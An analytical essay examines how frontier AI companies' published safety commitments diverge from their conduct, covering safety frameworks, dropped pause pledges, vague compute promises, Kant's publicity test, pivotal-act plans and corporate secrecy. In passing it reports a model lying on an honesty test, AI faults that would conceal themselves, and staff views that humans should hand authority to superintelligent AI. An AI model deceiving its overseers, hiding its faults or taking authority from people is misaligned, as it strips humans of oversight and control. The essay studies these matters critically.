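# What AI projects say they will do and what they do: choosing, stating and checking a public strategy

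## How an AI project's words and conduct come apart

Companies that build the most capable AI systems tell the public what they will do as those systems grow more powerful, and some later do something else. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a policy under which it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required similar documents. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

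A project is a private or public organisation that builds frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day. Its public strategy is what it tells outsiders it will do and why. Its operating strategy is the plan that actually guides its decisions, whether or not anyone has written it down. The two may differ from the day of the announcement, or they may agree at first and the project's conduct may later depart from both under pressure from rivals or events. Outsiders see the announcement and some of the conduct but seldom the operating strategy, so they have to infer which of these happened.

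### What a safety framework is

Many of the statements at issue come from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and puts stronger protections in place when a model has it. If the protections are not ready, the company holds the model back. OpenAI, for example, sets a "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

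The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that have a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other companies that have promised a framework but not produced one, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine companies and still found no full published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

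### Six kinds of statement

Frameworks, speeches and interviews all mix several kinds of statement. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of inconsistencies from the campaign group ControlAI, sets "What They Say" against "What They Do". The first column includes predictions, opinions and promises, although a company can break only a promise. It helps to separate six kinds of statement.

| Kind | Example | What would count against it | Source |
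|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025 | Records showing that it did not | Anthropic |
| Belief | Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI development going badly would mean "lights out for all of us" | Signs that Altman privately thought otherwise | ControlAI |
| Forecast | Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years | Three years passing without such a capability | ControlAI |
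| Aim | Anthropic means to launch "moonshot" research projects in information security | No serious attempt | Anthropic |
| Commitment | Meta will stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk | Meta carrying on | METR |
| Recommendation to others | OpenAI calls for global institutions that can slow AI development when needed | OpenAI working against such institutions | Future of Life Institute |

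A commitment is a statement about future conduct that the speaker invites others to rely on. A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. A commitment with an escape clause binds from the start but lets the project depart from it in stated circumstances.

"We will have the safeguards ready in time" can be a forecast, an aim or a commitment, and the grammar doesn't show which. A listener can learn more by asking what the project would have to do if the safeguards were late. It would have to correct its estimate if the statement was a forecast, account for its efforts if it was an aim, and do whatever it had promised, perhaps halt, if it was a commitment.

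The pause in Anthropic's policy is an example of this confusion. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, maintains that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wishes the original had given less of an impression of unilateral commitments. But a commenter under that post recalls Anthropic employees explaining, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy "binds them to a mast". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, but add that many readers took the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

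Readers can also mistake a belief for a commitment. ControlAI contrasts the view that the risk of extinction should be a global priority with Anthropic's lobbying for fines only after a catastrophe. The charge of inconsistency may be fair, but one can hold that view without promising to back a particular rule. A hurried reader may likewise suppose that a company has promised to do what it recommends to everyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now puts recommendations for the industry and the company's own roadmap in separate chapters.

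### Five ways a gap arises

The first explanation critics give is deliberate deception, in which the project announces one plan while following another. This is easy where a false promise is no harder to make than a true one. Proving it requires evidence that the people who approved the statement already intended something else at the time, such as a budget or memo from then or the testimony of someone in the room. Conduct two years later is much weaker evidence, because honest people also change their plans.

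A project's words and conduct can also diverge because its language is vague, even if nobody lies. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) discuss the word "alignment", which suggests harmony between AI and human values to the public but often means a narrow technical proxy in engineering practice, such as training a model on people's stated preferences. They argue that a speaker may sincerely mean one and still foreseeably benefit when listeners hear the other. The vagueness is plainer in companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as large as pausing development.

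In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that the model's "High" rating in cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity. A dispute like this is easier to settle with evidence from before it began, such as earlier drafts, internal guidance, or cases where the company applied one reading or the other.

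Other plans are sincere, but events or competition overtake them. Such plans leave evidence of what was done while they were in force. Anthropic can point to the filters it built to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on them. Anthropic says it changed the policy because government action was slow, politics had turned towards competitiveness, and some safeguards were too demanding for one firm. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats*).

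According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Competitive pressure is a less convincing defence because it was already foreseeable in 2023. Gallagher also quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies' scaling policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anyone assessing this defence can check whether the project considered the pressure in advance and made any provision for it.

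A project may make some promises that it could never have carried out. Anthropic's earlier policy pointed towards protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers as AI capabilities rose. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the highest such standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach protection against states within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something close to it. However, a project can always keep a promise to build no further without a safeguard, because it can stop building. On Karnofsky's account, Anthropic could not keep the promise and stay at the frontier, and a critic may fairly call that unwillingness. Estimates of cost and feasibility from the date of the promise would show whether Anthropic was unable or unwilling to keep it. There may be few such estimates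 for the later safeguards, because Anthropic had left them largely undefined.

The remaining possibility is that no operating plan exists. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe open research questions where one would expect safeguards against loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that one week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not cover coding models. xAI may have used a loophole, or nobody there may have had the job of checking the score before a release. Examining the company's release procedure would show which. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers lean towards the second explanation because they found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached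 threshold to a decision about deployment. A company that hasn't published a plan may still have one. The same reviewers credit Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, with dividing safety work between its model team and its security team.

All five look alike from outside, because an observer sees only a statement and then conduct that does not fit it. Whether the statement was a lie depends on what the speaker believed when making it. A gap between statement and conduct should raise suspicion only to the extent that liars leave such gaps more often than honest projects under the same pressure. When four competitors retreat from similar pledges, shared pressure explains a good part of it, but the retreats would fit equally well with four companies that had never meant their pledges. A project's good record also proves little if its promises were loose, since a company that said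 it "may consider" a pause has kept its word whatever it does.

Sometimes nobody has established whether an AI project's conduct differs from its words. Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, but no one set up a way to monitor them, and two years later it remained highly uncertain what the companies had done to fulfil them, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In a narrower case, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the complaint is right, OpenAI broke its commitment to publish, though it may still have carried out the assessments.

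### Who relies on the statement

TIME reported that Anthropic's leaders had for years held up the pause promise as evidence that the company would withstand market pressure. One critic replying to Karnofsky wrote that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specifics people had given about who promised what to whom, and who acted on it.

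An AI project's rivals have to decide whether to trust its promises. A rival that slows down in response to a promise loses ground if the promise is broken, but it may race for no reason if it distrusts a sincere one. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", with companies competing on safety. Karnofsky now thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity.

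What AI companies volunteer to do can set the level of what governments require, and it can also take the place of a requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most pro-regulatory ones failed. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, and the United States kept to self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the signatories do not follow through, there may be no federal rule requiring them to.

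Stelling and colleagues note that customers who build a company's model into their own products can inherit its operational and legal risks, and that investors can use a framework to judge their exposure. But investors also want returns, and Gallagher, following Hermle and Leicht, argues that those who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way. A company may therefore have to use the same sentence to persuade an engineer that it would stop and an investor that it would hardly ever need to. Karnofsky admits that however Anthropic had announced its change of policy, many people would have felt that it was sending the wrong message to some audience that mattered.

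## Choosing a strategy that can be defended in public

A project that has to satisfy engineers, investors, rivals and governments can avoid some trouble if, before writing anything, it chooses a plan it would be willing to explain to all of them. Philosophers have long disputed whether a plan that cannot be explained openly must be wrong, and both sides' arguments are useful to an AI company.

### The publicity test

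Immanuel Kant proposed the test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the general rule on which someone acts. One of his examples is a large state that intends to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. The large state cannot announce this rule, because the small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the territory. Kant took that as a sign that the rule is illegitimate.

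Kant meant his test only to catch wrong plans, so a plan that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. He also applied it to the rule, not to each act under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan a surprise operation against a mafia. They can't announce the date, but that hardly makes the operation unjust, and they could announce that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. A more serious difficulty is that Kant's examples all depend on whether other people could defeat the plan once they knew of it. A state too strong for anyone to resist could announce almost anything. So we also need to ask whether reasonable people would accept the rule, a question Kant's general remarks suggest.

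In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set a stricter standard: people choosing principles for their society should assume that everyone will know those principles as well as if they had all agreed to them, and should want this shared knowledge to have good effects. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) explains that this goes beyond banning doctrines that some people ought not to believe. Everyone might follow a rule without knowing that the others do, and Rawls wants them to be able to acknowledge it to each other. An AI company doesn't meet that standard if its rivals have only guessed its plan privately.

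Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Some acts do good only while they are rare. A lie may be justified now and then, but if everyone thought lying was generally permitted, the feeling against it would decay. He added that people should keep this opinion itself fairly secret. Bernard Williams condemned the view as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, and Eggleston calls the publicity condition question-begging and unreasonably demanding. Hooker (2010) replies in *Publicity in morality*, defending the opposing view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

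That quarrel is about moral theories, and a company could side with Sidgwick and still have good reason to be open about its plans. Sidgwick's exception depends on the secret being kept. AI companies employ thousands of people who change jobs, and courts can make the companies hand over documents. Any project that trusts its own judgement could also claim the exception, and outsiders could not tell the wise projects from the self-serving ones.

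For an AI project, the test comes down to four steps:

1. Write down the operating strategy, including what the project would do if it got far ahead, fell behind, or could not make a system safe.
2. List the people it affects, which will usually include staff, customers, rivals, governments and a public that never agreed to take part.
3. Ask whether any of them could defeat the plan by knowing of it, and whether the project could give each of them a reason they might accept.
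4. Where the answer is bad, change the plan or justify the secrecy under a rule that the project is willing to publish.

The last step has a precedent in freedom-of-information law. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because either answer would reveal its contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this practice as long as the public can debate the grounds for refusal and someone checks how officials use them. A company could similarly publish a list of the kinds of information it withholds and name an outside body that sees the withheld information.

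### Four strategies under the test

Anthropic is the best-known project that builds frontier systems partly to influence how others build them. This plan needs publicity, since rivals cannot copy an example they haven't seen. But the company has to admit that it is building something it considers dangerous and that, if its influence depends on staying at the frontier, it has a reason to give up any safeguard that would make it fall behind. An honest public version would therefore include what the company will not do to keep up, and what would persuade it that it isn't influencing others as it hoped. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most isolated AI leader, with strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners, and as the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic may be isolated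 because it kept to its principles, and rivals can copy a company they dislike. Still, a project that justifies itself by its influence ought to count isolation as evidence that the plan isn't working.

A project might instead plan to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work, and use its lead to stop everyone else. This plan puts it in the position of Kant's large state. The argument for the plan is that even if the first AGI is safe, somebody else may soon build one that is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has therefore argued that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to prevent this. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI.

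The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that merely intending such an act does harm. A laboratory known to hold the intention would frighten others, because its attempt might destroy the world by mistake. Rivals would then grow more desperate to carry out their own version first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. Critch thinks these harms could outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from ever happening. Secrecy would help only until someone who knew the plan left or talked.

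Critch still wants the outcome, but he would rather have many states and companies each carry out a part of it. He offers a simplified example, an "AI immune system" with a network of devices that could physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, and what violence would be used against countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, because vagueness makes a plan sound less scary than it is. Others who think a pivotal act may be necessary add that if there is even a one-in-ten chance that it is, making the subject shameful leaves humanity worse prepared.

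Yudkowsky's reply weakens Critch's example, because a worldwide power to switch off computers is alarming whoever holds it, but it does much less to weaken Critch's point about trust. Both replies are reasons to debate pivotal acts openly, so a company that privately adopted such an act as its plan could not use either reply to defend itself. Critch's predictions about how rivals and recruits would behave are conjecture, though, and he was glad to report that no successful laboratory was aiming to carry out such an act on its own. A laboratory with an overwhelming lead might be able to announce the plan safely, since nobody could stop it, but it would then have to explain why the rest of the world should accept this.

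Stopping alone is the easiest plan to admit, because nobody can defeat it by knowing about it and the people it is meant to protect have little to complain about. But it may not achieve anything. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own. A company that announces its stopping point in advance also shows rivals where they can overtake it and investors what they stand to lose. But a company that stops silently loses much of the benefit, because outsiders will take the pause for a technical problem and no government can point to it as an example. Choosing between stopping and staying at the frontier requires guessing what rivals would do, and the publicity test doesn't help with that.

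A project that will slow down only if others do must say so, or its rivals won't know there is a condition to meet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026. Three days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. The companies could do both consistently, because a company with a conditional plan keeps racing until the condition holds. But a company that never wanted the condition to hold would also keep racing, so a conditional plan is useful to outsiders only if the company names the rivals that matter, defines slowing down, and explains what it is doing to bring the condition about.

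### What a project may keep secret

Projects have respectable reasons for keeping quiet. Thieves and hostile states could misuse technical details, and competitors could copy them. News of a breakthrough might make everyone race harder, and the public might panic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects company leaders to find such reasons persuasive, and thinks the result would be a catastrophe. In 2025 he guessed that the public usually hears of a new capability three to nine months after it appears inside a company. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, even while using it to automate their own research. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy, according to Kokotajlo (2025) in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, and a similarly tiny group of executives and White House officials would decide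 which warnings to take seriously. Some faults would lead an AI system to conceal them, and once the system was more capable than its makers, one such fault might be enough for disaster.

Kokotajlo's ethical objection applies even if the system turns out to be safe. The small group controlling it would hold unprecedented power over everyone else, and he thinks even good people would feel tempted to abuse that power. For instance, they might fear standing trial for reckless decisions they had made and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

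He used to believe the opposite, that openness would start an intense race that a careless or power-hungry project would win, so the best hope was for the good guys to reach AGI first. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying regardless of what the American public is told. He cites the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. The argument is good for foreign powers but weaker for other American companies, which have no comparable spies and might learn from an announcement that a certain approach works.

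One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that publicity would spread power at all. The commenter argued that if developers tried to let humanity decide what an AGI should want, either the American government would take over the process or the result would be close to random, because nobody has a reliable way to combine so many people's preferences. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the safety argument for openness. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into checking whether the systems are safe, which would be useful no matter who ended up in charge.

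Kokotajlo proposes a compromise. The company would publish how capable its internal systems are, along with its safety case, which is its argument that it isn't endangering the public. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. He concedes that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details.

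The compromise works because the reasons for keeping technical details secret don't apply to aims. Security is a good reason to withhold weights, and to withhold details of a software flaw until someone has fixed it. Competition is a fair reason to withhold training methods. Neither is a reason to hide what a project would do with a decisive lead, or who would decide. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re: how to talk in DC*, an unnamed writer's comment on how AI safety advocates should speak to politicians, similarly argues that private thoughts and plans are fine, but that society should know who is behind what and "what we're generally up to".

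It is harder to decide when to disclose capability levels, because just knowing that something works can help a rival. A project could publish a rule for how long it will wait before announcing a new capability level. Fear of alarming people is the poorest excuse for secrecy, because the people who would be alarmed are the ones who bear the risk. A company that thinks the alarm would be groundless can publish its evidence. Otherwise people hear about the risk anyway, in a less useful form. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had come to question whether some internal models could safely be released at all, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Kokotajlo wanted companies to volunteer this sort of information.

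### When there is no plan to publish

The first step of the test assumes that there is a strategy to write down. In 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI doubted that Anthropic and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had one. Rob Bensinger wrote up their challenge to both labs to produce an alignment plan and publish it "with sensitive parts fuzzed out". They praised OpenAI for having just published its own plan, although they disagreed with it. Yudkowsky's impression was that the other two had no plan, even in secret.

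Bensinger did not expect events to follow any plan, but he saw value in having one because a project has to state its crucial assumptions in one place to write it. People can then notice that two assumptions conflict or that one has turned out false. The plan could branch where the future was uncertain, and could stay abstract where details would help others build AGI. But it had to be more concrete than working out how to build AGI and trusting the company to be especially careful once it had AGI.

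Several readers complained that MIRI should have shown the two companies a draft. One of them made the more substantial objection that it would be very surprising if either company had done little strategic thinking, but less surprising if it had no consensus or clearly written document. Yudkowsky, judging from outside, could not tell these cases apart. A company without a written plan may still make sensible decisions, but nobody, including its own staff, can check them against a plan.

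A critic and a Google DeepMind researcher later had much the same argument online, about whether that company has a roadmap for dealing with a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The critic defined a roadmap as a list of the core technical problems with some plausible solutions to try, and offered ten-to-one odds that projects on the scale of the Apollo programme had one early on, even if many details changed later. The researcher answered that the company did have a roadmap by that definition, in a safety paper of more than a hundred pages that the researcher had helped write. But the researcher thought this had almost nothing to do with what people in AI safety usually mean by a plan. The critic still doubted that the paper dealt with superintelligence.

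So part of the disagreement was about the word "plan". A research agenda lists things to try, but a plan in the sense that matters to the public also covers what the company will do if none of them works by the time it could build the system. The critic also argued that a company without a roadmap should say so loudly, inside and outside the company, because its leaders could then change course or use the admission to argue for slowing the race. That seems right whoever was correct about the paper.

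In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, as Axios reported. This is more candid than most official documents. The public's obvious next question is why the company keeps building AI, and an employee can't answer that on the company's behalf in a post.

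### When staff views and the official line differ

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported another difference of this kind at Anthropic, this time over how much control humans should keep. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported this alongside several public remarks by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from humans. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make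 worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In a reply the same day, Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Castro, he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably the ones Axios had quoted. A spokesperson said the report "speaks for itself" and Axios stood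 by it.

Both accounts could be true. Amodei denied holding a view about government, but the report's most newsworthy claim was about what some of his employees think, which his denial doesn't address. That claim is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous and the report gives no idea how many employees share the view. Mills also cites an old product vision slide, made public in litigation, that describes a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide confirms that internal documents do become public, but a slogan from several years ago is poor evidence of what guides the company now. Amodei's distinction is reasonable for cars and cancer drugs, but it is less clear for his own example of AI systems distributing resources, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

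Employees elsewhere hold similar views. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed person building AI at one of the big labs who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people, and who says "it's not my preferred outcome". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the industry's "silent consensus". He told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. The difference between expecting a handover and welcoming it matters for what a company has to disclose, because an employee who expects one may be working to prevent it, while one who welcomes it may be helping to bring it about.

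A company cannot answer for everything its employees believe, and if it had to, it would soon tell them to keep quiet. But it should disclose the beliefs that guide its decisions. If the people who decide how to train Claude, or what Anthropic asks of governments, think that humans should eventually hand over authority to AI, that view is part of the operating strategy, and the company should tell the public about it. If the employees who hold this view have no such role, the company need do little more than let them express it under their own names.

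In August 2026 OpenAI started a blog whose posts convey their authors' views and not the organisation's, as Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. His lecture appeared there in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a similar note. Readers can see that he is a senior employee, but not whether OpenAI agrees with him. Kokotajlo would go further and let employees publicly criticise the company's safety case without having their posts vetted first. Many employees already speak out. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition in July asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development.

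It is worse when leaders themselves say one thing in public and another in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleged that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear privately. Axios reported that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. None of them gave an example of an executive's public and private statements side by side, so the allegation remains unproved. If it is true, the company owes the public a correction from those executives, and a personal blog would not be enough. Amodei likewise owes the public a statement of whether he stands by, narrows or withdraws his old remarks on handing over decisions, because a general denial leaves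 readers to guess.

Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta had also spoken against a handover. Castro observes that Altman's comments resemble Amodei's stated position and that the divide may be narrower in practice than it sounds. One could test this by asking each company which decisions it would refuse to automate, even if customers wanted it to. Amodei has partly answered, saying that deployment may need to slow or stop where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision.

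## Wording the statement so that it can be tested

A list of decisions that a company would refuse to automate is useful because the company's later conduct could contradict it. Commitments should be testable in the same way. A commitment is testable if two people who distrust each other could look at the same records and agree on whether the company kept it.

### The parts of a testable commitment

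A testable commitment specifies who acts, what triggers the act, what the act is and when it is due. It also specifies who judges compliance, what would release the company from the promise, and what the company will publish either way. "We will devote significant resources to safety" specifies only a vague act. The table shows a testable version for an imaginary company, using example figures. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

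| Part | What the vague pledge leaves open | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "We" could be anyone | The chief scientist, who controls the computing budget, |
| Trigger | No starting point | from 1 January 2027, whether or not a new model is in training, |
| Act | Money, staff or chips? Does product testing count as safety? | will give at least 15% of the company's chip-hours to research projects on a list published before each quarter begins, |
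| Deadline | None | in every quarter until the end of 2030, without carrying hours over. |
| Judge | Presumably the company | An outside auditor with access to the usage logs will measure the share. |
| Release | The company can quietly stop | The board may suspend the pledge for one quarter at a time, by a recorded vote with published reasons. |
| Publication | Nothing | The auditor will publish the share within 30 days of each quarter's end, even if it is below 15%. |

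The promised act needs the most careful wording. If a company promises a certain amount of safety research, chip-hours are harder to fudge than money, because the company can count salaries, offices and ordinary product testing as spending on safety. The company has to publish its list of projects in advance, or staff could relabel work they had already done. If it could carry unused hours into later quarters, it could leave all the research to the last quarter, by which time it might have finished a dangerous model.

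Naming an office also lets outsiders ask what became of it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The Charter's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

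In its promise to help a value-aligned rival that is close to building AGI, OpenAI stated clearly what it would do and gave the trigger a probability and a period. But it didn't say whose estimate of the probability counts, which matters because most of the evidence would be inside the other company and forecasters disagree widely about AGI. It also didn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and companies that compete on safety seldom think their rivals are safer. The promise applies only if the rival would get there "before we do", so it never takes effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead. A company that didn't want to help anyone could keep to this wording indefinitely. OpenAI could have fixed much of this by asking a named outside panel, say twice a year, whether any rival met the test, and publishing the answer.

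OpenAI nonetheless cited the clause as a reason to trust it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles that guide OpenAI's work, and the promise to assist a rival is not among them. In the nearest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in one respect, since it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but it is a forecast, with no threshold and no duty to stop competing. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* found the whole document softer and more flexible than principles ought to be.

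The new principles did not withdraw the clause, and the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website after they appeared. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and he could have started by stating whether the 2018 promise still binds the company.

### Twenty per cent of what?

A pledge to spend a percentage of something can be tested only if readers know what it is a percentage of and what counts toward it. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a new team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Near the top of the post, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and that it expected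 many teams to contribute. The first statement suggests that the new team would get the computing power, but the second would let OpenAI count computing power used by any team that worked on the problem.

Readers also disagreed about which total the fifth referred to. "To date" seems to mean the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post reported a fifth of the computing power secured over the next four years, and Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, took it to mean a fifth of the company's computing resources. The difference is large for a growing company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years.

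*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* (Kahn, 2024) reports, from one source, that nobody ever explained to the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The first schedule would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the 2023 amount, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's questions.

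The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Even if the sources were right, the pledge's wording makes a breach hard to prove. OpenAI could say that it had until July 2027 and that other teams' work counted. That defence is hard to believe from a company that had just closed the team it had called its "chief basic research bet", but OpenAI could not have used it if the pledge had set a yearly minimum and named the recipient.

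### Adjusting to a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more carefully worded. It allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

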